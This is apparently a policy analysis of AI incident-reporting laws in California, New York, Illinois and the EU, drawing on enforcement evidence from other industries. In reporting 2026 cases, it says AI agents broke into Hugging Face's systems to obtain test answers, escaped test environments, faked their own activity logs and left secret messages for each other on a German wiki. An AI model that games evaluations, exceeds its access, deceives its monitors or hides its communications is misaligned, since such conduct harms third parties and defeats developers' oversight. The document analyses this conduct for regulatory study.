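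Under SB 53, a developer may not stop certain employees ("covered employees") from telling internal or external authorities about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on what it has done in response. It must pass their disclosures to its officers and directors at least quarterly, except to any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

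Covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees with other responsibilities. An engineer who maintains servers could be the first to notice an agent using them without permission, yet might not qualify. Other California laws may still protect such an engineer, as Luskin acknowledges, but the engineer would have to work out which ones before deciding whether to speak.

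Luskin also argues that the law sets too high a bar for what an employee may disclose, because it relies on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk with high thresholds for casualties and damage. She says the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, protects employees who report in good faith and sets no monetary threshold. Her objection is strongest for an employee who is worried about a danger that has not yet materialised. It is weaker for an employee who knows that the company has failed to file a required report, because that failure is itself a violation and the employee doesn't also have to show a catastrophic risk. Luskin's list of critical safety incidents also omits the deception category, which is the most likely to give such an employee something to disclose before anyone is hurt.

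Employees who report an event like the wiki incident could still have difficulty claiming protection. If it was not a critical safety incident, failing to report it to California was not a violation, and an employee would have to rely on the catastrophic-risk ground. That may be hard because nobody died on DseWiki. The protection covers reports to authorities and within the company, so it would do little for someone who spoke to a journalist, as Reuters' sources did.

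The law also gives whistleblowers little financial support. Employees can ask a court to order an end to retaliation and can recover their legal fees if they win, but Luskin notes that the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages. It offers no reward like those in qui tam suits. Even if California gave a whistleblower 30% of the maximum fine, the $300,000 might not make up for losing a well-paid job and the chance of another in a small industry.

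Bonta alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If he proves this, it would mean the company was making its unreported events less likely to be discovered. Sources still spoke to Reuters, which suggests that any such effort did not fully succeed.

### Reviewers and auditors

A company can also invite outside researchers to investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to three researchers: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research who was working with METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that OpenAI could redact their report. They also write that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

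The investigation gave the public information that no web search could have produced. But it was about the attack on Hugging Face, and a reviewer investigating one incident isn't necessarily looking for others. The report was published on 26 August, nine days before the wiki story. If Reuters' sources are right that officials had known about the wiki for weeks, OpenAI probably knew about it when the report came out. The reviewers could have described the attack accurately without telling readers about the wiki.

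Regular audits could cover more, but the auditor's independence then becomes crucial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers checked the auditors' reports and found that they systematically put emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher.

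The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. They also sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accurate work. Auditors in this group reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers tested the reforms as a package, they can't cleanly separate the effect of each one.

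The Illinois audits will be more like Gujarat's old system, because each large developer will commission its own audit. Illinois could copy parts of the reform by choosing the auditors itself or having a second team repeat some of their work. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat. Measuring chimney smoke is a routine skill, but few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of those may already work for one of its rivals.

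## What penalties do to reporting

If a company expects neither a fine (F) nor an added loss of reputation (R), it loses nothing extra by staying silent, however likely the event is to come out. Auditors and whistleblowers therefore matter more when exposure would bring a fine or further damage the company's reputation.

The fine a company can expect depends on both the maximum in the statute and the chance that an authority imposes any fine. The maximum can be high even when that chance is very low. The FDA could have collected billions of dollars from the sponsors of unreported clinical trials, but researchers found no sign that it had fined anyone.

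### One fine and 217 paper mills

Some of the best evidence on fines comes from water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month. The records contain 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Fifteen of the 23 authorities imposed no fines for these pollutants.

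Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year and by about 27% in the second year. Their model accounted for inspections, the season and differences between mills. A crude comparison gives a similar result, with violation rates 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years.

Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the mill that paid the fine. The researchers think this is because local regulators have wide discretion, so a mill can't tell from the statute how likely a fine is and has to learn from what happens to its neighbours. Formal notices and administrative orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

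The size of the fine seemed to matter much less. A 1% larger fine was associated with only 0.11% fewer violations, which would mean that doubling a fine reduces violations by roughly 7%. That estimate is shaky because much of the variation it relies on is between years with a fine and years without one. Shimshack and Ward also cite a 2002 study by Stafford, which found fewer hazardous-waste violations after the maximum penalty rose. A higher maximum may therefore reduce violations by itself, though Stafford had no data on the penalties authorities actually imposed.

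These studies measure pollution, but a mill that feared a fine might have falsified its reports instead of cleaning up. Shimshack and Ward checked for falsification and found no sign of it. Mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, even after a recent fine. The check isn't conclusive, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand and a mill could have behaved better during the visit.

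Mills also had a strong reason to report honestly. Admitting a violation usually cost nothing, since fines were rare, while employees who deliberately falsified a report could go to prison. A large frontier developer in California may face the opposite incentives, because reporting a serious incident could cost it tens of millions of dollars, while the fine for not reporting it is at most $1 million. We therefore can't assume that one fine would cut underreporting by AI companies by two-thirds.

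*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), a wider review, found that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack), a later survey of pollution, safety and tax rules, also found that enforcement deters violations, but concluded that deterrence can't fully explain how firms behave.

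### When the market punishes more than the regulator

Companies that mislead investors usually lose less to fines than to the damage to their reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The loss of reputation, meaning lower future sales and higher costs of borrowing and contracting, was more than 7.5 times as large.

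According to the University of Washington's summary of the result, for each dollar by which a firm inflated its share value, it loses that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth comes out. About $0.36 of the additional loss is expected legal penalties and $2.71 is lost reputation.

Polluting seems to damage a firm's reputation less than publishing false accounts does. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little sign of a separate loss of reputation. Investors and lenders have good reason to distrust a firm that gave them false accounts. People living downstream from a paper mill may be just as angry, but they often aren't its customers.

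The break-even probability of detection depends heavily on which pattern AI incidents follow. For the developer whose report would cost $50 million and whose maximum fine is $1 million, it would fall only from 98% to about 85% if the loss of reputation were 7.5 times the fine. If the developer lost as much reputation as the average firm in the 2008 study, around $176 million, it would fall to 22%. An incident that exposed customers' data might produce a loss on that scale, because it would harm people who can take their business elsewhere, but concealing a model's escape from a test environment might not. These studies also rely on share prices, which privately held developers don't have.

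### Cruise

Self-driving cars have one of the longest records of mandatory incident reporting for AI systems. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance (Standing General Order 2021-01).

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which many of its employees already knew about.

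Three authorities penalised Cruise a total of about $2.1 million for its incomplete account. The California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024, and Cruise agreed that September to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement in which prosecutors deferred the criminal case until November 2027.

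Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. We can't tell how much of this followed from the incomplete reports, because the department might have suspended the permits over the crash alone.

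Pollution enforcement can also cost companies far more than the fines. American companies paid $168 million in fines in the 2011 fiscal year, but enforcement required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution controls, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*.

California, New York and Illinois do not license frontier models, so they could not suspend a permit when a developer fails to report. The European Commission has a similar power, since it can restrict a model's availability in serious cases. A developer may fear a restriction more than a fine, but it may also be more reluctant to report if it thinks an honest report could lead to a restriction too.

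### Tesla's late crash reports

Cruise filed promptly but left something out, while the main question in Tesla's case is lateness. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most fell under versions of the order that required a report within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

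In September, NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter that lists 123 potentially late reports. The agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, including the date the first employee was notified, and what employees did to discover the crash. It also asked about an allegation that owners had told Tesla, through complaints and warranty claims, about crashes the company may never have reported. Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to answer. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed the inquiry as open in late April 2026.

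NHTSA has not established a breach in any of these documents. The deadline runs from when Tesla has notice of a crash, so a report filed months later could still have been on time if a fault kept the crash data from reaching the company, unless somebody there already knew about the crash.

The potential penalties are much larger than those in the state AI laws. According to the letter, Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it fails to answer, with a cap of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. The crash-reporting order is based on the same section of the law. At the daily maximum, 123 reports would reach the cap if each were about 41 days late.

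A daily fine also gives a company that has missed a deadline a reason to file soon, because each further day can increase the total. California caps the penalty per violation and sets no daily rate, so a developer that has missed the 15-day deadline has less to gain by filing on day 20 instead of day 200.

Regulators can also encourage reporting by making it cheaper. Carmakers had complained about the cost of crash reports, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in 2025 that his department had "streamlined the process", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting*.

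### Uber's security chief

A company can absorb a fine that would barely affect the manager who decided to stay silent. Prosecuting the manager removes that protection.

In November 2016 hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen data from the company. The theft affected about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified under oath in that investigation days before. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later.

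A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. The Gree executives each received more than three years in prison.

Sullivan's first crime depended on an investigation already being under way, and his second required active steps to hide the hackers' crime, so neither was simply a failure to notify. The consumer product law in the Gree case, by contrast, placed the duty to report on directors and officers personally. The penalty clauses of the American AI laws apply to large frontier developers, so an AI executive who let a deadline pass without reporting would face less personal legal risk than either Sullivan or the Gree executives. An executive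 who lied to investigators about the incident could still face prosecution under general criminal law.

One conviction can't show whether security chiefs now report more breaches. It probably makes them more careful about what they sign and more willing to involve lawyers. As a result, chiefs who have the authority to file could report earlier, but reports could also be slower if everybody waits for legal advice.

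### When fines bring too many reports

Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions, and authorities can fine them for failing to report one that turns out to be money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that if the fine is too high, banks file so many reports that the useful ones become hard to find.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 50 of which launder money, and its checks classify nine in ten correctly. The checks flag 45 of the laundering transfers and 95 innocent ones. If the bank reports those 140, the government gets a short list of transfers, about a third of them criminal. The 860 unflagged transfers include only five that launder money.

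The bank must then decide whether to report the unflagged transfers as well. Let c be the cost of filing a report, p the chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering, and q the chance that the government uncovers it without a report. Filing is the cheaper choice when

p × q × F > c

Here p is 5/860, or about 0.6%. If a report costs $100 and q is 10%, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $172,000. The government then has a list of all 1,000 transfers, 5% of them criminal, and knows no more than if it had received no reports.

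In this model, banks are fined for failing to report but not for filing useless reports. Takáts's 2006 working version shows that as fines rise, the likelihood of prosecuting a laundering transfer first increases and then falls back to where it started. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because banks spend money on checks and reports that give the government no information. Takáts proposes lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report, so that banks have a reason not to file the weakest ones.

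American data up to 2004 fit this account. Fines for neglecting the duty to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the data don't prove that excessive reporting caused the fall in prosecutions.

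Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most countries reports increased while the quality of information fell, because firms feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands avoided this problem. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports because of the inspections, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is better evidence than Takáts had, because it follows individual banks instead of national totals. But it tests inspections, so it doesn't rule out his claim about very large fines.

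A higher fine might lead AI developers to report minor incidents before serious ones. Suppose a developer has a minor event that would cost $20,000 to write up and has a 5% chance of being legally reportable. It also has a serious incident that it certainly must report, at a cost of $50 million. Each has a 5% chance of coming out if the developer says nothing, and we ignore reputation. With a $1 million fine, the developer reports neither. With a $600 million fine, silence about the minor event has an expected cost of more than $1.5 million, so the developer reports it. Silence about the serious incident has an expected cost of $32.5 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting it, so the developer does not report it.

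AI authorities are less likely than banking ones to be overwhelmed by reports, because there are few frontier developers and their reports contain more information. In Takáts's model, the government can see only whether the bank filed a report. Reports under the European Code should describe the harm and the chain of events, and reports in California should explain why the event qualifies, so an official with enough expertise could read them and set the weak ones aside.

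A fine could also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. The bank in the model risks a fine whether or not it checked the transfer, so it has a reason to check. The deadlines in the AI laws, however, start when the developer discovers an incident or has grounds to suspect one. Even under New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief triggers, somebody has to learn the facts first. A developer that monitors its models poorly may never reach that point, and a heavier fine for late reports would give it one more reason not to improve its monitoring.

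### The AI laws' penalties so far

The maximum US penalties are very small relative to developers' revenues. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of sales, for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is about 26 minutes of sales. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is less than an hour and a half of that developer's sales. The EU's maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which equals about 11 days of sales.

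No authority appears to have imposed a penalty for failing to report an AI incident under any of these laws by December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General must seek penalties in court, so a case would be hard to miss even though the incident reports are confidential. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on other laws, according to press accounts.

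The European Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. One set covered the safety and security of general-purpose models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

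A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same EU maximum. The Office can ask a developer directly about incidents, and a false answer may be easier to prove than a missed deadline because the Office would have the answer in writing.

The lack of fines isn't yet evidence of leniency, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months and California's law had been in force for less than a year. But like paper mills in states that had never imposed a fine, developers now have to guess whether anyone will enforce the maximum penalty. A first fine could change their expectations quickly, at least in the jurisdiction that imposed it. Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills responded only to their own state's authority, so we can't infer from their results whether an EU fine would make a developer more likely to report on time in California.

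## When the company decides whether an event counts

An authority can fine a developer for not reporting an event only if the law required a report, and the developer is usually the first to decide whether it did. The developer decides by applying the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before it must be reported. Some thresholds are clear. An American employer whose worker dies in an accident on the job, for example, knows it must report the death to OSHA. The thresholds in the AI laws use much vaguer terms, such as "deceptive techniques" and "catastrophic risk".

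When a company files no report, outsiders can't tell whether it decided that it didn't have to, broke the law by not reporting, or had no incidents that year. Researchers who studied New York City's bias-audit law call this problem "null compliance". Companies decide whether that law applies to them, so a missing report doesn't show whether a company broke it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, category by category

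OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to find the answers to the test they were taking. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI said its models were responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

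OpenAI told the public about the event. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the event against the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it to California.

Three kinds of incident are easy to rule out because they require actual harm. Access to a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents for a time, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so that doesn't count, and neither would any access the agents gained to weights. The third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk, covers disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and nothing published about the intrusion suggests losses on that scale.

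That leaves the deception category, under which an event has to meet three conditions at once.

The model must have used **deceptive techniques against its developer** to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition by trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the agents may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

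Better evidence came on 26 August, when the outside researchers to whom OpenAI had given access published their report. According to the local news site Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for each other. Developers rely on logs to see what their models are doing, so faking them is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than leaving a test environment is.

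An event doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as the two knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. KQED's reading would exclude many unexpected events during tests, when models may have fewer safeguards than usual.

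**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this condition would be the hardest to meet. The intrusion resembled the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but it lacked the scale. A developer can argue that an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial damage is far less serious than a disaster with more than 50 casualties. Someone arguing for a report could reply that the condition is about risk, and that the same conduct against a hospital could kill people. The word "increased" is also hard to apply because almost every improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, so a court would have to decide how much is material.

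Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the limit on evaluations doesn't apply and a 20% chance that the event shows materially increased risk. If the three questions are independent, the chance that the event meets all the conditions is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or just under 10%. Lawyers slightly more inclined to report might put the chances at 80%, 90% and 50%, which gives 36%. So without lying, a developer with a commercial reason to stay silent can take a somewhat favourable view of each condition and conclude that it probably doesn't have to report.

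This uncertainty also lowers the fine a company can expect for not reporting. If there is a 10% chance that the law required a report, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of about $100,000, even if the Attorney General is certain to learn of the event and sue.

Arnold and Llerena object that the threshold is circular. The government is supposed to learn from incident reports whether a model deceived anyone and how dangerous it is, but under these laws somebody has to know this before a report is due. Only the developer can search its logs for the answers, and the state has no easy way to check the developer's conclusion.

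### California's answer

State officials agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the outside researchers published their findings about the logs. No court has ruled on the question, but if the office is right, it would have been lawful not to tell California about the hack.

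The office later defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because a report of stolen payroll data would reveal nothing about a company's models, and many such reports could bury the useful ones. But an AI company's models carried out the attack at Hugging Face, and the state wants to learn what models can do without permission.

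Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The emergency office could take a position on the Hugging Face attack only because the attack was already public.

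### How the categories were narrowed

An earlier draft of SB 53 had a lower threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

The amendments limited some incident categories to actual harm, probably theft of weights and loss of control. The committee's list doesn't name the categories, but these two now require death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable as a loss of control. Many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has since admitted, according to California's lawsuit, might also have been reportable.

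In an earlier analysis, the committee described a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold to 50 people and counting serious injuries as well as deaths. This made no difference to the Hugging Face case, which had no known casualties.

Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations to the legislature on the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These recommendations don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the Attorney General's removed power would not have covered it either, so widening that definition takes a new law.

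Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim, and Wiener has an interest in making it. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though he didn't consider the work finished.

### A European report that may not have been due

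The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. It covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to the harms for which the Code of Practice sets deadlines, except cybersecurity breaches. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that companies have widely criticised the definition's terms as vague.

OpenAI nevertheless filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) compared the event with the definition and found no good match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights. Unwanted posts on a mostly abandoned website are also hard to describe as serious harm to property.

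Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission has said which provision the report was filed under. When the Commission confirmed it had the report, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Two things may explain why OpenAI reported an event it might not have had to report. Hennis points out that under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have seemed inconsistent with that. Without the filing date, we can't tell whether OpenAI filed before or after Reuters published its story. If it filed before, the EU system led it to disclose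 an event that the public knew nothing about. If it filed afterwards, the report revealed little and did the company little harm.

OpenAI also told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told it about three organisations whose systems its models had entered during tests. Commission officials said both companies informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, this presumably means before its own announcement, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack first.

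The Act probably did not require OpenAI to report this incident either. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official thinks the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and no court has settled the matter.

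A narrow reading may protect a company less in the EU than in California, because the Commission can ask questions whether or not a report was due. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office may evaluate the models itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breach or sanction.

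California's Attorney General can also investigate, and he has subpoenaed OpenAI. But he began after the attack was public, whereas the AI Office can ask every developer of the most capable models the same questions without waiting for an incident to become public.

### What investors have to be told

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have made similar judgments for decades. They must disclose certain events only if the events are material, which US courts take to mean that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important. The company itself judges whether an event is material, and for something uncertain, such as a possible lawsuit, it weighs how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

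A 2026 study looked for 307 AI incidents in US securities filings and found that companies had specifically described only four of them, or 1.3%. Companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 303 cases, because an incident can do great harm to a few people without mattering to investors. Suppose an incident gives a company worth $1 trillion a 5% chance of losing $2 billion in court. The expected loss is $100 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, and its lawyers could reasonably call the incident immaterial.

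Calculating a compliance rate from the 1.3% would require knowing how many of the 307 incidents were material. If only four were, companies described all of them, but if 100 were, they described 4%. Even then, some of the omissions might not be breaches, because US law has no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as it arises. The study does show that securities filings contain very little information about AI incidents.

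In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the Securities and Exchange Commission to say which AI incidents are material. They suggest counting systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of access to an essential model supplied by another company. Such guidance would leave companies less room for interpretation. But these are mostly events that cost a company money, so a model's escape from a test environment might still not qualify. The guidance also wouldn't help with developers that don't have to file with the Commission.

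### Reporting near misses

The Hugging Face attack can be seen as a near miss, since the same failure might have injured people if the agents had broken into a different organisation.

Near-miss reports can help an authority learn about a danger earlier, even when most near misses go unreported. If a certain kind of failure causes grave harm once in every 100 occurrences, an authority that is told only about harm will wait for 100 failures on average before it receives its first report. If developers also reported one in ten of the harmless failures, the first report would typically arrive after about ten failures.

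*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to see what AI could borrow from them. It discusses design choices such as whether the agency that collects reports should also be the regulator, and how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. In American aviation, for example, pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

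The EU's AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but as Hennis points out, the EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to consider them when they identify risks, review their safety frameworks and update their Model Reports. The AI Office receives the Model Reports, so it may learn about some near misses indirectly, but the company still decides which ones are important enough to update the report.

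Near-miss reporting also creates a new problem, because somebody has to judge what could have happened. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. Those cases are easy to recognise, but a model might have tried something forbidden and failed in many other runs, and a developer could reasonably count all of those as near misses or none.

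### Thresholds that do not require harm

Legislators could instead name events that developers must report even if nobody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control. They would also have developers report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

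In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower change, asking California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The quoted proposal is about monitoring, so California would have to add a separate duty to report such conduct. If California used OpenAI's wording as a reporting threshold, that threshold would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the wiki incident, because anyone could edit the wiki and its pages were public.

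| Threshold | Hugging Face attack | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California's current law | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| California's law with no harm condition for loss of control | Probably covered | Arguably covered |
| OpenAI's wording, if used for reporting | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Covered | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident | Doubtful | Doubtful |

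A lower threshold would produce more reports, which would take developers more time. It could also discourage developers from looking for problems. In Arnold and Llerena's example, a company must report whatever its risk assessments find but decides how thorough they are, so it can avoid reports by assessing less. They would therefore set minimum standards for the assessments.

To limit the burden on companies, they suggest requiring only brief reports on the wider class of events and keeping more demanding reports for the narrow categories in today's laws. Most reports could be periodic. When an event is urgent, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later. They would also let companies submit some information in anonymous or aggregated form. That would make companies less afraid to report, but officials couldn't easily ask a particular developer what it had fixed.

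Even if companies reported more incidents, the reports might not be more useful. A developer could meet California's brief requirements without saying how it discovered the incident, how long that took or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident.

### Who can change the threshold

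Nobody can list in advance every event worth reporting, so Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have limited power to revise the reporting rules. An agency could add a new kind of event soon after it first occurred and drop one once it was well understood.

This would also have drawbacks. Developers would have to keep up with changing rules, and the agency would need staff who understood the technology. An agency under political or commercial pressure could use the power to raise the threshold. Legislators can raise it too, as the drafting of SB 53 shows, but they have to pass a bill in public.

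California doesn't appear to have changed its threshold since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that the definition of a critical safety incident "remains narrow" and mentioned no amendment.

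They also wrote that no escape by an AI agent had so far clearly met the definition, which New York and Illinois will start using in January 2027.

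## When evaluation results must be published

If the law only requires companies to publish the results they have, a company can avoid publishing a bad result by never running the test. For example, a developer could skip a test that would show its model is able to break into another company's systems. It can't choose whether such a break-in will happen. Weak monitoring can keep the developer from learning about an incident it would have to report, but a victim may still tell it. Nobody outside the company is likely to give it the result of a test on a model it hasn't released.

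### How a publication rule can discourage testing

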